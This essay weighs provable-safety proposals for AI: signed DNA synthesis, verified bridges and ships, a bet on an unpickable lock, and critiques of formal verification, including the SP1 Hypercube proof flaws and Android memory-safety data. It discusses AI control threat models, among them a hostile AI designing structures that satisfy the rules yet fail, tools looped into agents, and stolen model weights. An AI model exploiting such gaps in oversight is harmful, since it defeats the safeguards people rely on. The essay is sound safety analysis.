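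A commenter doubted that anyone understood human values well enough to formalise social systems. Omohundro answered with voting and prediction markets, which the commenter considered much more feasible but of little use against dangers such as bioweapons designed by AI. Omohundro said the ambition was low only for the initial stage, because people can't fully trust a contract until the hardware and software that carry it out are secure. That explains the order of work, but it doesn't show that the later stages are possible. He also wants social mechanisms that resist manipulation, which would require a precise definition of manipulation.

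### What a DNA synthesiser would have to prove

DNA synthesisers are machines that build strands of DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. To prevent this, they would require a proof of safety before the synthesiser operates, but they don't explain exactly what would have to be proved.

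Dickson took them to mean a proof that the requested sequence is harmless. He showed that this is out of reach, because it would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. The body has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell much simpler than a human one, in perhaps the most advanced simulation of its kind. Dalrymple and colleagues lend some support to his reading, since one of their examples is an AI that verifies, for a given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit.

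Omohundro replied with a simpler proposal, in which a government body or a committee of scientists would decide which DNA sequences are safe and sign each one digitally. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given text but that anyone can check. The synthesiser would refuse to make any sequence whose signature was missing or wrong. The specification is that the machine makes a sequence only if the authority has signed it. Proving this requires a model of the software, the signature scheme and the physical path from the controller to the chemicals, but no model of cells or viruses.

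A synthesiser that accepts only approved, signed sequences is a much better proposal than the one Dickson attacked. It is also safer than a list of forbidden sequences, which is closer to another suggestion by Dalrymple and colleagues, a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Suppose the list forbids one sequence of 1,000 letters. DNA has four letters, so there are 3,000 ways to change one of them and about 4.5 million ways to change two. Some of the altered sequences may be just as dangerous, but none is on the list. A machine that accepts only approved sequences rejects them all because nobody has signed them.

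The drawback of an approved list is that it also blocks every harmless sequence not yet approved. In the thread under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, Hatfield-Dodds had asked readers to specify safety for a biology lab without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, who works on making DNA synthesis secure. With such a list, Esvelt would have to ask the committee each time he wanted a new sequence.

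The list also leaves the hardest judgement to people. If the committee wrongly believes that a sequence is harmless, or an impostor persuades it to sign, the synthesiser will make the virus even though the theorem is still true. The bank's help desk has the same weakness, but the committee is in a better position than the clerk, who has to deal with an impatient caller. The committee can take weeks, examine the sequence itself and require several signatures.

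Dickson's other objection to both versions is that even with a perfect proof, a buyer can't be sure that a particular machine is the one the proof describes. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Tegmark and Omohundro take this seriously, and cite a known attack in which a tiny extra component on a chip slowly charges up and eventually lets the attacker in. They would protect the factory, track each device after it left and design hardware that is easy to inspect. Dickson expects this to require intensive and continuous physical inspection, whereas anyone can check a proof at home.

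### A database server, a bridge and a ship

Other participants in the forum debate criticized extending proof from software to the rest of the world. One of them, a great supporter of proof-carrying code, thought it well within reach to prove that a program has no buffer overflows, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But he asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in an old MySQL database server somewhere on the internet. The program might crash the server through a sequence of requests that are each ordinary.

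Chlipala's argument concerns proving that a program resists attack, which requires knowing only the program and what it may do. Proving that the program harms nothing else also requires knowing how everything else will respond to its output, including through bugs that nobody has found. The commenter thought this was beyond any technique he had heard of, and that biology would be far harder.

I would not expect Omohundro to dispute this, since his own aim is to make infrastructure safe against attack.

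He would prove the database server secure, so that no sequence of requests from anyone could bring it down. This protects only servers that someone has replaced with proved versions. Until a server is replaced, a gatekeeper could let the program contact only a short list of known machines, which is safe but rules out much of what people want programs to do. The method also doesn't cover the people who read a program's messages, because no one can replace them with proved versions.

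Omohundro used bridges as his example. He wrote that the world has about five million bridges, and that they rarely fall down because engineers have precise rules for building them. An AI that designs bridges could prove in Lean that its design follows the rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer. Some historical evidence supports him. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

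A commenter replied that if he were in charge of a bridge, he could follow every rule and still make it collapse. The rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. Suppose the rules require a footbridge to carry a certain weight but don't cover the rhythm of footsteps. An honest engineer would probably never build one that sways dangerously when a crowd walks in step. A hostile designer could search for such a design and provide a valid proof that it follows the rules.

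Omohundro conceded that today's engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary. He had meant first of all that a proof could show that a designer had followed the existing rules, which is useful when the designer is careless or corrupt. Against a hostile AI, he would model everything the adversary could do and rule out the dangerous possibilities region by region, much like splitting the range of *x* above. But the model would then have to include rhythm and anything else the AI might think of. The commenter has the stronger argument, because a proof that a design follows the rules offers little protection against someone looking for gaps in them.

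Omohundro also brought up the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit one of its piers. Six people died. He asked why the backup generator hadn't kept the propulsion running, and why nobody had designed the bridge to survive such a collision.

One commenter doubted that proof would have helped much, because a safe voyage depends on more than design. Managers have to approve the design without removing safety features, shipwrights have to build it properly, the operator has to maintain the ship, and nothing too unusual can happen during its life. All this has to go right for some 60,000 ships. Suppose that each of these five stages, counting design, has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident over the life of a ship. The total risk is then 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, and a perfect design would reduce it to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about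 3.9%. The commenter thought that design errors were rarer than the other failures, in which case the gain would be smaller still.

It is also unclear how much physical detail a proof about the ship's power supply should cover. The proof is trivial if it relies on a circuit diagram, where a power source never fails, and impossible at the level of atoms. In the same discussion, Omohundro answered that nobody can prevent all physical failures, but that engineers can limit their probability and the damage they do.

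He agreed with the commenter about today's ships. But he expects robots to do much of the physical work in future, and every ship to have a detailed digital copy. Formal rules could then govern the raw materials, construction and maintenance as well as the design. If this worked, it would meet the objection, but the project would be far larger. It would also depend on the sensors, since a maintenance record with a valid signature can still contain a false reading. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest comparing several sensors, which makes deception harder, and they list developing trustworthy sensors among the unsolved problems.

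Another commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post estimated that the whole programme would take at least five to ten years of work on the scale of the Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI to help. Omohundro thought AI would do most of the work. The commenter accepted that, but worried more about changing people's habits and replacing physical infrastructure. Omohundro suspected that big changes would come only after AI had caused disasters, and wanted detailed plans ready by then.

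### The bet on an unpickable lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of useful projects includes a mechanical lock that is provably impossible to pick. This project is a good test of the programme because a lock is small and cheap but has to withstand physical attack by an intelligent opponent.

Picking a lock is similar to timing the bank's password check. A lock with five pins, each of which has to rise to one of six heights, has 6⁵ = 7,776 possible keys. But a lockpicker can often feel when a single pin is in the right place, so he can work on one pin at a time and needs at most 5 × 6 = 30 attempts. Omohundro would separate the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that decides whether it is correct, so that the lockpicker can't learn anything about the right key from the parts he can touch.

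Someone would still have to define lock picking. Commenters asked whether the definition would cover an electronic key that senses pressure and adjusts its shape, or a custom device that no locksmith has yet imagined. It presumably wouldn't cover a robot arm taking the real key from the owner's pocket.

Hatfield-Dodds, who had turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, predicted that nobody would attempt the lock, or that an attempt would fail in design or manufacture or produce a lock that could be picked. He called the lock a compact crux for the whole approach and offered to bet on his prediction. Omohundro declined, saying he was arguing that such projects should happen, not that they would. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

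Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless somebody has produced a lock with a formally verified design, including a proof that it cannot be picked mechanically, and made at least three consistent copies. The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys, and pickers may study the lock in advance. If such a lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to open it, for instance in a public challenge at DEF CON. Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and all fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone produced the lock, each gives half his stake to charity. A member of the LessWrong team agreed to settle disputes.

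At these odds, Goldhaber needed a better than 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of winning for the bet to be worth taking. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project combining physical and digital security to start within six months, and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how far AI progress alone might get. By 21 July 2026, nobody had posted a result in the thread.

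If Hatfield-Dodds wins because no one built the lock, the programme will have gone more than two years without producing one of the simplest physical objects on its own list, while AI was getting much better at proving things about software. That result would not show that such a lock is impossible.

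## The case against giving provable problems priority

Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson both welcome verified software. They object to giving a problem priority on the grounds that someone can write a proof about it, when nobody knows how to specify the dangers that worry them most. Hatfield-Dodds's case doesn't depend on whether anyone builds the lock. Computer scientists had much of this argument decades before anyone applied it to AI, and later practice settled parts of it.

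### The attacks of 1979 and 1988

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program verification was "bound to fail". Mathematicians come to believe a theorem, they said, after colleagues read the proof, retell it in their own words and use it in other work, sometimes finding a mistake. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. A proof that a program meets its specification gets no such scrutiny, because it can fill dozens of pages even for a tiny program and nobody wants to read it. De Millo and colleagues concluded that such a proof can't give anyone a reason to trust the program.

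"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) predicted that an automatic verifier, if anyone built one, would never print "VERIFIED" for a real program. The paper also denied that small proofs would add up to large ones. Working software is full of patches and special cases (the payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates), and changing a single line might mean starting the proof again.

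Proof checkers answered the main argument, because people no longer have to read the proofs. Programmers have since verified substantial programs, including the seL4 microkernel used in the HACMS helicopter and much of CompCert, a compiler that translates C into machine instructions. According to a reader's comment under Lipton's *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019), researchers tested many compilers on randomly generated programs and found bugs in every one, but found none in the verified part of CompCert after about six years of processor time.

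Other parts of the 1979 paper have lasted better. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that what people want from a program is informal while a specification is formal, so the step from one to the other (the world-specification gap) can't itself be a proof. Forty years later Lipton had mixed feelings about the paper, but he still asked who proves that the specification is correct. De Millo and colleagues also warned that people who believe a system can't fail will remove its safeguards, a problem that better proof checkers don't address.

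*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* made excellent observations, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport says in a note on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*. He complains, however, that it compared sensible engineering without any verification to a view held only by the most naive supporters of verification, although he admits that there were quite a few of them. Critics today can also choose the weaker opponent, since Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that proof is the only path to controllable AI is much easier to attack than Dougherty's plan to prove some pure functions.

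In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform is "not even a theoretical possibility". People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure. But a program runs on a physical machine, and people can learn what a physical machine will do only from experience. For example, a proof about a bank's software can't guarantee that a thief won't flip a bit in the memory chip.

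Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a short refutation of the claim that programs cannot be verified. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is always true, such as "the program either stops or doesn't", then every program meets it and the proof takes one step. Verification is therefore possible, but this specification guarantees nothing about the program's behavior. The refutation does not show how much a useful specification can guarantee about a real machine.

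*The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) gives a better answer to Fetzer's argument. Since Newton, physicists have proved theorems about a model of the planets that nobody can show to be exactly right, yet the model is accurate enough to land people on the moon. Programmers likewise assume that the chip and the compiler work, and deal with failures of those assumptions by other means. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who would stop testing once there is a proof. The seL4 developers still test the code that the proof takes for granted, the versions of the kernel that have no proof, the kernel's speed, and whether the verified functions do what their users intended.

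Paulson doesn't think testing could replace proof. A driver who tries a car for an hour can guess how it will handle a steep hill. But a computer can work well in tests and still fail under one specific condition, like a car that drives well but explodes if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

Fetzer was wrong that verification is hopeless, but he was right that a theorem about a running program is really about a model of the machine it runs on. Dickson's critique of proofs about AI starts from this second point.

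### Dickson on models of the world

Dickson compares the hopes for AI with what engineers can already prove. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk of failure to software. At those rates, 50 of every 100 missions would fail, 10 of them because of software, so proofs that removed every software fault would still leave 40 failures. Dickson uses the figures to show how much a proof about code leaves out, but they also support verification as one layer of defence. Saving 10 missions in 100 would be a large gain even if the other 40 still failed.

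Dickson's best comparison is with self-driving cars, where lives are at stake and companies have spent heavily. The cars' sensors are noisy and miss things, and even the number of other road users nearby may be uncertain. Engineers apply formal methods to parts of these cars, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Dickson also argues that proofs about physical products would be so valuable that several would exist by now if they were remotely practical. This argument is fair where nobody knows how to write the model a proof would need. It is weaker where the obstacle was the effort a proof takes, because AI is now reducing that effort.

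He concludes that people will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world, over short periods. Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that this is a false choice between certainty and a mere estimate. A proof can also establish a bound, for instance that a part has at most a 1% chance of overheating if the model is right.

She also thinks it may be enough to prove safety over short periods. Suppose a car has a sophisticated controller that hasn't been proven safe and a simple backup that can always bring it to a safe stop from certain positions. Before each move, a verifier checks that the car will still be in one of those positions two steps later. If it can't confirm this, the backup takes over while it can still stop the car safely. This is a good answer to the objection about time, because nobody has to prove anything about the whole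 journey, but the list of safe positions still depends on a model of the brakes, the road and the other drivers.

Dickson's second objection is that the most serious threats, such as disinformation, are too complex to model. To prove that a chatbot's answer will mislead nobody, someone would have to predict who will read or hear it after a user posts it, emails it or puts it in a speech, and what those people will believe. Even defining disinformation is difficult, since a genuine photograph misleads people when someone presents it as a picture of a different event.

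The data for such a model are also missing. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping one cubic millimetre of a human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes. A simulation would still have to predict what the brain does next.

The task need not be as hard as the brain map suggests, because a useful model can leave out most of the detail. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest thing to model, but the engineers represented it with three extra springs, and the robot could still beat most people. Rubber is an easy case, though, because unlike an adversary, it can't deliberately behave in ways that the model fails to predict.

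Ammann concedes much of the rest of this argument. She doesn't think her approach is promising for chatbots, because language is too open-ended to specify safety in it. She also considers it less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless there are enough people for their differences to average out. A bank can predict fairly well how many customers will phone tomorrow, but not whether one tired clerk will believe one caller. So Ammann and Dickson largely agree about the help desk, but disagree about whether the provable problems are worth a major investment in the meantime.

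Dickson's third objection is that AI will not help with the part of the job that most needs it. In 2024 he saw good evidence that AI would speed up proving, but little that it would soon write models of biology or gather the data for them. Experts have already spent millions of hours on such models, and he doubts that many more expert-level workers, human or artificial, would finish them. If the job needs an AI well beyond human ability, the safeguards cannot be in place before that AI exists. Tegmark and Omohundro had raised a similar worry, that an AI might need to reach human level before it could turn all its knowledge into code that people can check.

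He was right about proving, as the proofs about 123 libraries show. The evidence since then on specifications is more favourable to AI than he expected. A 2026 audit by a researcher working with a language model found mistakes in the specifications of a verified virtual machine that nobody had noticed when its makers announced the proofs. But the model could compare those specifications with an official standard that defines what each instruction must do, and no such standard exists for misinformation. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft parts of a model and search for surprising consequences of a specification, while people decide what is correct. That would save a great deal of time wherever people can recognise a wrong answer.

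### Hatfield-Dodds on the whole system

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool with about a million users. A programmer states a property that should always hold, and the tool searches for inputs that break it. The tool doesn't need a full specification, and it usually doesn't prove that the property holds. So he knows from experience how much people can get from methods that take less work than proof.

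*Formal Verification is Overrated* calls the inside of a neural network intractable. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Simplifying the arithmetic by treating the numbers as real numbers doesn't help, because the resulting theorems can be false of the computer. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶ again, so *x* + 1 is not always greater than *x*. Ammann largely agrees, and her plan doesn't rely on proofs about large networks. The objection doesn't apply to proving a login server secure.

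His view of safety is more relevant to priority. In the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI*, he argued that safety is a property of a whole system together with its social setting. A bank that checks only its server will think it is secure even while its help desk gives passwords to impostors.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, have similarly claimed that safety is not a property of an AI model. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* accepts several of their points but rejects the conclusion that safety work on the model is misplaced. Some measures work best in the model, others in the system around it or in the place where people use it, and choosing between them takes judgement. The same reasoning applies to the bank. Its safety depends on the server, the chips and the clerks, but the bank can still improve them one at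 a time. It has to judge a proof by how much total losses fall, and a finished proof might not reduce them at all.

Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes using AI to write verified tools, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Some researchers hope to avoid dangerous AI agents by building only tools, which solve the problems people give them and don't act on their own. He thinks this arrangement is unstable. A user can ask the tool which action would be best, let a short program carry it out, feed back the result and ask again. This loop turns the tool into an agent, and verifying the tool doesn't prevent anyone from writing the loop.

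Omohundro replied under Ammann's post that this is why people need infrastructure that even a powerful AI can't subvert. He added that the problem would be simpler if powerful AI needed enormous data centres, which governments can regulate, but that even models small enough to run on a phone might soon be able to do harm. That strengthens Hatfield-Dodds's point, since a check built into data-centre chips doesn't constrain an AI running on a phone.

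Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent their time on threat modelling. This is a sensible place to start, but it can still lead people to choose proof. DARPA began HACMS with a threat model and decided to use proofs. A bank that began with a threat model might work on its software first, because Mandiant attributed more intrusions to software flaws than to phishing.

### Whether proof draws effort to the wrong problems

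One of the critics' concerns is that money and talented people may go to proving software secure because progress there is easier to measure, even if manipulation is the worse problem. A team that proves software can report how many theorems it has proved, but nobody has a comparable number for progress against manipulation.

Commenting on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates of Guaranteed Safe AI talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, and about the urgent need for rigorous guarantees on powerful AI when asked why it matters. He granted that different people often make these two arguments. Still, if the feasible cases are not the important ones, success in the feasible cases would be little evidence that the approach works in the important ones.

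Ammann's programme at ARIA moved from gatekeepers for powerful AI to cybersecurity. That move is at least consistent with his complaint, although she attributed it to poorer prospects for international agreement.

The bank can also reasonably prefer a problem because it is tractable. Suppose that phone fraud costs the bank $10 million a year and flaws in its server cost $4 million. If a year's work could cut phone fraud losses by 2% or server losses by half, it would save $200,000 on phone fraud or $2 million on the server. The bank should then fix the server first, although phone fraud is the bigger problem. But suppose that bugs of the kind a proof can exclude account for only $300,000 of the server losses. Halving those would save $150,000, so the bank should work on phone fraud first. The critics are right to object if the bank skips this calculation and judges its work by the number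 of theorems it proves.

Favouring what people can prove can also lead them to choose software that works less well. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues described an algorithm called Reverse Cuthill-McKee, which engineers had used for years because it worked far better than the original version, although nobody could prove that it was better. A rule that put provable software first would have led them to use the worse one. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best.

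### What people hear in "verified" and "guaranteed"

The critics also fear that a proof will make people careless. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect. Designers who believe that a system can't fail leave out the extra protection they would otherwise build in, so when it does fail, the failure is enormous.

Expecting a proof can lead experts to leave out a safeguard. Euclid was a programming language designed for verification, and its designers made no special provision for handling errors in a running program, because "Runtime software errors should not occur in verified programs." But this is a single case from the 1970s, and the seL4 developers, who do have a proof, kept testing.

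A more recent case shows how much more a label can imply than the proof establishes. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified 62 instructions of SP1 Hypercube, a virtual machine, which is a program that imitates a processor. SP1 Hypercube also produces a certificate that lets others check a result without repeating the whole computation. Developers of the Ethereum blockchain treat such machines as security-critical.

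Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, went through the list and found complete, correct proofs for 51 of the 62 instructions:

| State of the proof | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 51 |
| Rests on an unfinished step (four of these also have the wrong specification) | 6 |
| No theorem at all | 3 |
| Theorem is empty, because its assumptions contradict each other | 1 |
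| Theorem assumes away inputs that the official standard allows | 1 |

The empty theorem came from a copying error that made it assume a certain value was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof checker correctly accepted the proof even though it established nothing about the instruction. Once someone removed the error, the intended theorem was easy to prove. The four wrong specifications described instructions that load a single byte from memory, while the real instructions load two or four. Alex Hicks found these mistakes by having a language model list every theorem with its assumptions and compare them with the standard.

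The last row of the table hid a bug in SP1 itself. One instruction adds two numbers to find the address of the next instruction. The standard requires it to round an odd sum down to an even number, so if the sum is 1,001, the program should continue at 1,000. SP1 left out the rounding and accepted only sums divisible by four, so it would crash in this case. The theorem was still true because it assumed that the sum was divisible by four. An ordinary test suite that anyone can run exposed the bug.

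Programs rarely need that rounding, so the practical damage was probably small, although an attacker might have used the bug to crash the machine. Succinct fixed it in the next version, but Gunton and his colleagues did not try to update the proofs to match. De Millo and colleagues had described this difficulty with changing programs in 1979.

Gunton credits Succinct with listing many of its assumptions, but still found significant misleading statements in the announcement. He adds that many technical people regard verification as the final tool, making testing and auditing unnecessary. Similar exaggeration surrounded HACMS and Viper, a microprocessor that a British defence ministry research establishment designed for safety-critical uses. Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* uses Viper as an example to discuss the limits of formal proof. According to Paulson, Cohn's published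 critique targeted claims that overstated what anyone had verified. Such warnings are more credible because they come from people who work on verification and want it to succeed.

These cases are good evidence that announcements claim more than the proofs establish, but much weaker evidence that people then take less care. Showing that they do would require giving the same component to two groups of engineers, telling only one group that it was verified, and counting the tests each group ran. Somebody did run the standard tests on SP1, though only after the announcement.

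Even if the effect is large, it is mainly a reason to describe proofs more accurately. Gunton makes three recommendations, none of which would require proving less: proving a few theorems about the whole system instead of many about its parts, recording exactly which version each proof covers, and having someone new to the work and an AI review it before anyone makes a public claim.

The word "guaranteed" is harder to defend. Hatfield-Dodds remarked that monitoring an AI for anomalies while it runs is an excellent idea, but would be pointless if anyone believed they had a guarantee. Monitoring would still be useful, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and monitoring can detect signs that it is wrong. But few people who hear the name Guaranteed Safe AI would suspect such a condition. Supporters disagree about what the name implies. In the discussion of Ammann's post,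 one wrote that the approach supplies some layers of Swiss cheese and isn't meant to be a magic bullet, and another replied that they didn't think of it that way. Dougherty, who rejects any claim to a complete solution, dropped the name from his newsletter.

### Whether software security is AI safety

In the same thread, a commenter wrote that fixing the sorry state of software security would be great but is "not really an AI safety agenda", though they later added that it could be part of one. A world without exploitable bugs could still contain an AI that misleads its users or pursues goals nobody intended. Ammann doesn't dispute this, and leaves the problem of the AI's goals to other researchers.

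Others in the thread replied that an AI company can't keep its AI safe if somebody steals it. One commenter imagined a company that builds a trustworthy and very capable AI and counts on its help to slow down a race towards more dangerous systems. A thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, could use the same AI to defeat that plan. The commenter thought none of the leading companies could yet protect its weights from a determined state. Another pointed out that the argument applies even for people who don't want a slowdown, since almost any plan for safe AI suffers if a hostile government has a copy of the model.

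This is a convincing reason to count computer security as part of AI safety. It is a weaker reason to pursue proof, because a state that wants the weights can also bribe or deceive an employee who has access to them. Proving the company's servers secure would remove some of the state's options, but how much that helps depends on how easily the state can use the others.

The critics' better argument is economic. The commenter who questioned the agenda also thought that AI might make secure software cheap enough to become normal. If banks and software companies are going to pay for proofs anyway, a safety researcher's time adds little there and could do more good on a problem that has no paying customers. Dougherty, by contrast, chose his work on the assumption that nobody will do it by default.

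## Whether closing one route lowers the total risk: the evidence from memory safety

Proving a bank's server free of flaws protects the bank much less if the thieves it stops all phone the help desk and trick the staff instead. Nobody has secured enough software to see how thieves would respond, but programmers have come fairly close with memory-safety bugs, which languages such as Rust largely prevent. Companies adopted these languages while criminals were still tricking staff out of passwords, and few people now think the companies should have waited until somebody solved phishing.

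Supporters of proof can reasonably ask why proved software should wait when memory-safe languages did not. But the analogy with memory safety helps them only if removing memory bugs reduced the harm attackers do, and there is much better evidence about the bugs than about the harm. Memory-safe languages are also far cheaper than proofs.

### Fewer memory bugs in Android

If the bank had written `store_name` in ordinary Rust, trying to store a ninth letter would have halted the program instead of changing `logged_in`. A thief might still use this to crash the server, but not to get into Benjamin's account. A proof that the write never happens would prevent the crash as well.

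Google has published some of the best figures on how such a language affects a large system, its Android operating system, which contains a great deal of C and C++. In 2019, memory-safety errors accounted for more than 70% of Android's vulnerabilities, and Microsoft attributed about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed to the same cause. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) argues that using memory-safe languages for new code is enough to reduce the risk quickly, so developers don't have to rewrite all their old code. By 2025, the memory-safety share of Android's vulnerabilities had fallen below 20% for the first time, according to Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

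Memory bugs can fall as a share of all bugs without falling in number. If a system has 50 memory bugs and 50 others one year, and 50 memory bugs and 200 others the next, the share drops from 50% to 20%. In Android the number fell too, from 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to Google's counts as reported by The Hacker News (2025).

Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is close to 1,000 per million. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its bugs, and a rate calculated from one bug is very imprecise. But even if the same code contains ten more, the rate would be 2.2 per million, about 450 times lower than for C and C++.

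The one bug was a buffer overflow, like the bank's, in a library that decodes images. It was in a block of code marked "unsafe", where Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks. Such blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. Google fixed the bug before release. Defence in depth would have stopped an attacker from exploiting it anyway, because Android's memory allocator puts forbidden zones next to large blocks of memory, and a program that enters one crashes.

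Rust also seems to have saved Google work. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Google withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the same people wrote both, but Google didn't assign the work at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of tasks developers chose for Rust.

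The analogy with proof is weakest here. If Rust makes programmers faster, Google was right to adopt it even if every thwarted attacker found another way in. A full proof usually adds work, so it has to be justified mostly by the harm it prevents, and how attackers respond therefore matters much more.

### Two ways thieves might respond

Suppose that in any year the bank has a 30% chance of being robbed through its software, a 2% chance through its hardware and a 40% chance through deception. These numbers are invented. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one robbery is 1 − 0.70 × 0.98 × 0.60, or about 59%. If a proof removed the whole software risk, this would fall to 1 − 0.98 × 0.60, or about 41%. The drop is 18 percentage points rather than 30 because in some years thieves would also have succeeded by another route.

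In this model, proving the software secure also makes work on the help desk more valuable, which is a reason to do both. Ending all deception would cut the yearly risk from 59% to 31% if the software still had its flaws, a drop of about 27 points, and from 41% to 2% if the software were already secure, a drop of about 39 points.

Suppose instead that the bank faces a single gang that always takes the cheapest route. A robbery costs the gang $20,000 through the software, $200,000 through the hardware and $5,000 through deception (these numbers are also invented). The gang therefore phones the help desk, and would do so whether or not the bank had proved its software secure.

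The proof would matter even with this gang if software were the cheapest route. If a robbery through the server cost only $1,000, closing that route would raise the gang's cost to $5,000, and it would give up on any robbery worth less than that.

Real thieves are probably somewhere between the two models, since some can write code but can't impersonate a bank customer, and for others the reverse is true. At the first model's rates, software accounts for 30 robberies in 100 years. If half of the thieves behind them switched to the phone and succeeded as often there, the proof would prevent 15 robberies. It might still be worth buying, but the bank would be wrong to pay for it as if it prevented 30.

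Both models treat each route as a complete way in, but many attacks take several steps. A thief might trick a clerk out of a password and then need a software flaw to get from the clerk's account to the payment system. Closing either route stops him. Phone spyware also often uses several flaws in a row. Vander Stoep argues that fewer memory bugs make the other defences stronger, because attackers use these bugs to get past them.

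### What makes deception the cheaper route

Finding a software flaw can cost a lot, but reusing it can cost little. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a gang spends $100,000 finding a flaw in a program that 1,000 banks use, and then $10 exploiting it at each bank. Each robbery costs $110. Phoning a help desk costs $200 of a skilled caller's time and works one time in ten, so a robbery by phone costs $2,000 on average. If the vendor proves the program secure, the $110,000 that would have paid for 1,000 robberies pays for only about 55 by phone.

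Next, suppose an AI caller costs $5 a call and is as persuasive as a human one. A robbery by phone would then cost $50, less than one through the software, so the gang would already be using the phone before the software was proved secure, and the proof would save nobody. The case for proof depends partly on how many victims one flaw reaches, whether someone has to talk to each victim, and how much AI lowers the cost of those conversations.

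Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software, that let strangers upload files to a company's server. At least four groups probably used it before SAP issued a patch in April 2025, and six more used it afterwards. By contrast, one of the best-known phone gangs, which Mandiant calls UNC3944, calls help desks, poses as employees and asks for new passwords. Each call takes a person's time and may fail.

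Deceiving one person can also harm many victims if that person works for a supplier. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's findings (Kutscher, 2026), describes attackers who break into companies that provide online software, steal the keys stored there and use them to enter the customers' systems. An employee who gives such an attacker the first password may expose hundreds of firms that the attacker never called.

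Thieves can also buy access to already compromised companies from criminal brokers. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* puts the typical price at about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. A gang targeting one particular company has little reason to spend $100,000 on a new flaw if a broker is selling a working password for $700. Proving software secure probably does more against gangs that want to rob many companies at once.

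AI's effect on how easily attackers can deceive people is still hard to see in the breach figures. *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (Virtualization Review, 2025) reports that people click on 54% of AI-automated phishing emails and 12% of standard ones, though email filters are equally likely to block both. Verizon studied 793 malicious users against whom Anthropic had taken action. Of the techniques for getting into a system that these users sought AI help with, 44% were phishing and 32% exploited software flaws. Yet phishing's share of break-ins has barely changed in several years.

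One possible explanation is that AI improves bad phishing emails without making them much better than the good ones criminals already sent. But it's too early to be confident, because Verizon's cases end in October 2025, before the latest models came out. AI is also making software flaws easier to find, and if it reduces the effort for both routes by the same factor, the easiest route stays the same.

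### How break-ins begin

Several companies publish yearly figures on how attackers first get in. Verizon combines data on more than 22,000 breaches from nearly a hundred contributors, and its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) gives separate figures for the financial sector. Mandiant counts the intrusions it investigated for clients. SecurityWeek reports Mandiant's separate figures for cloud systems, which are computers and software that companies rent over the internet. Microsoft has published figures from its own incident-response team.

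| Cases | Exploited software | Stolen or abused credentials | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| All breaches (Verizon) | 31%, up from 20% | 13%, down from 22% | Phishing 16%, unchanged; pretexting 6% |
| Financial sector (Verizon) | 22% | 15% | Phishing 20% |
| All intrusions (Mandiant) | 32% | 9%, down from 16% | Voice phishing 11%; email phishing 6%, down from 14% |
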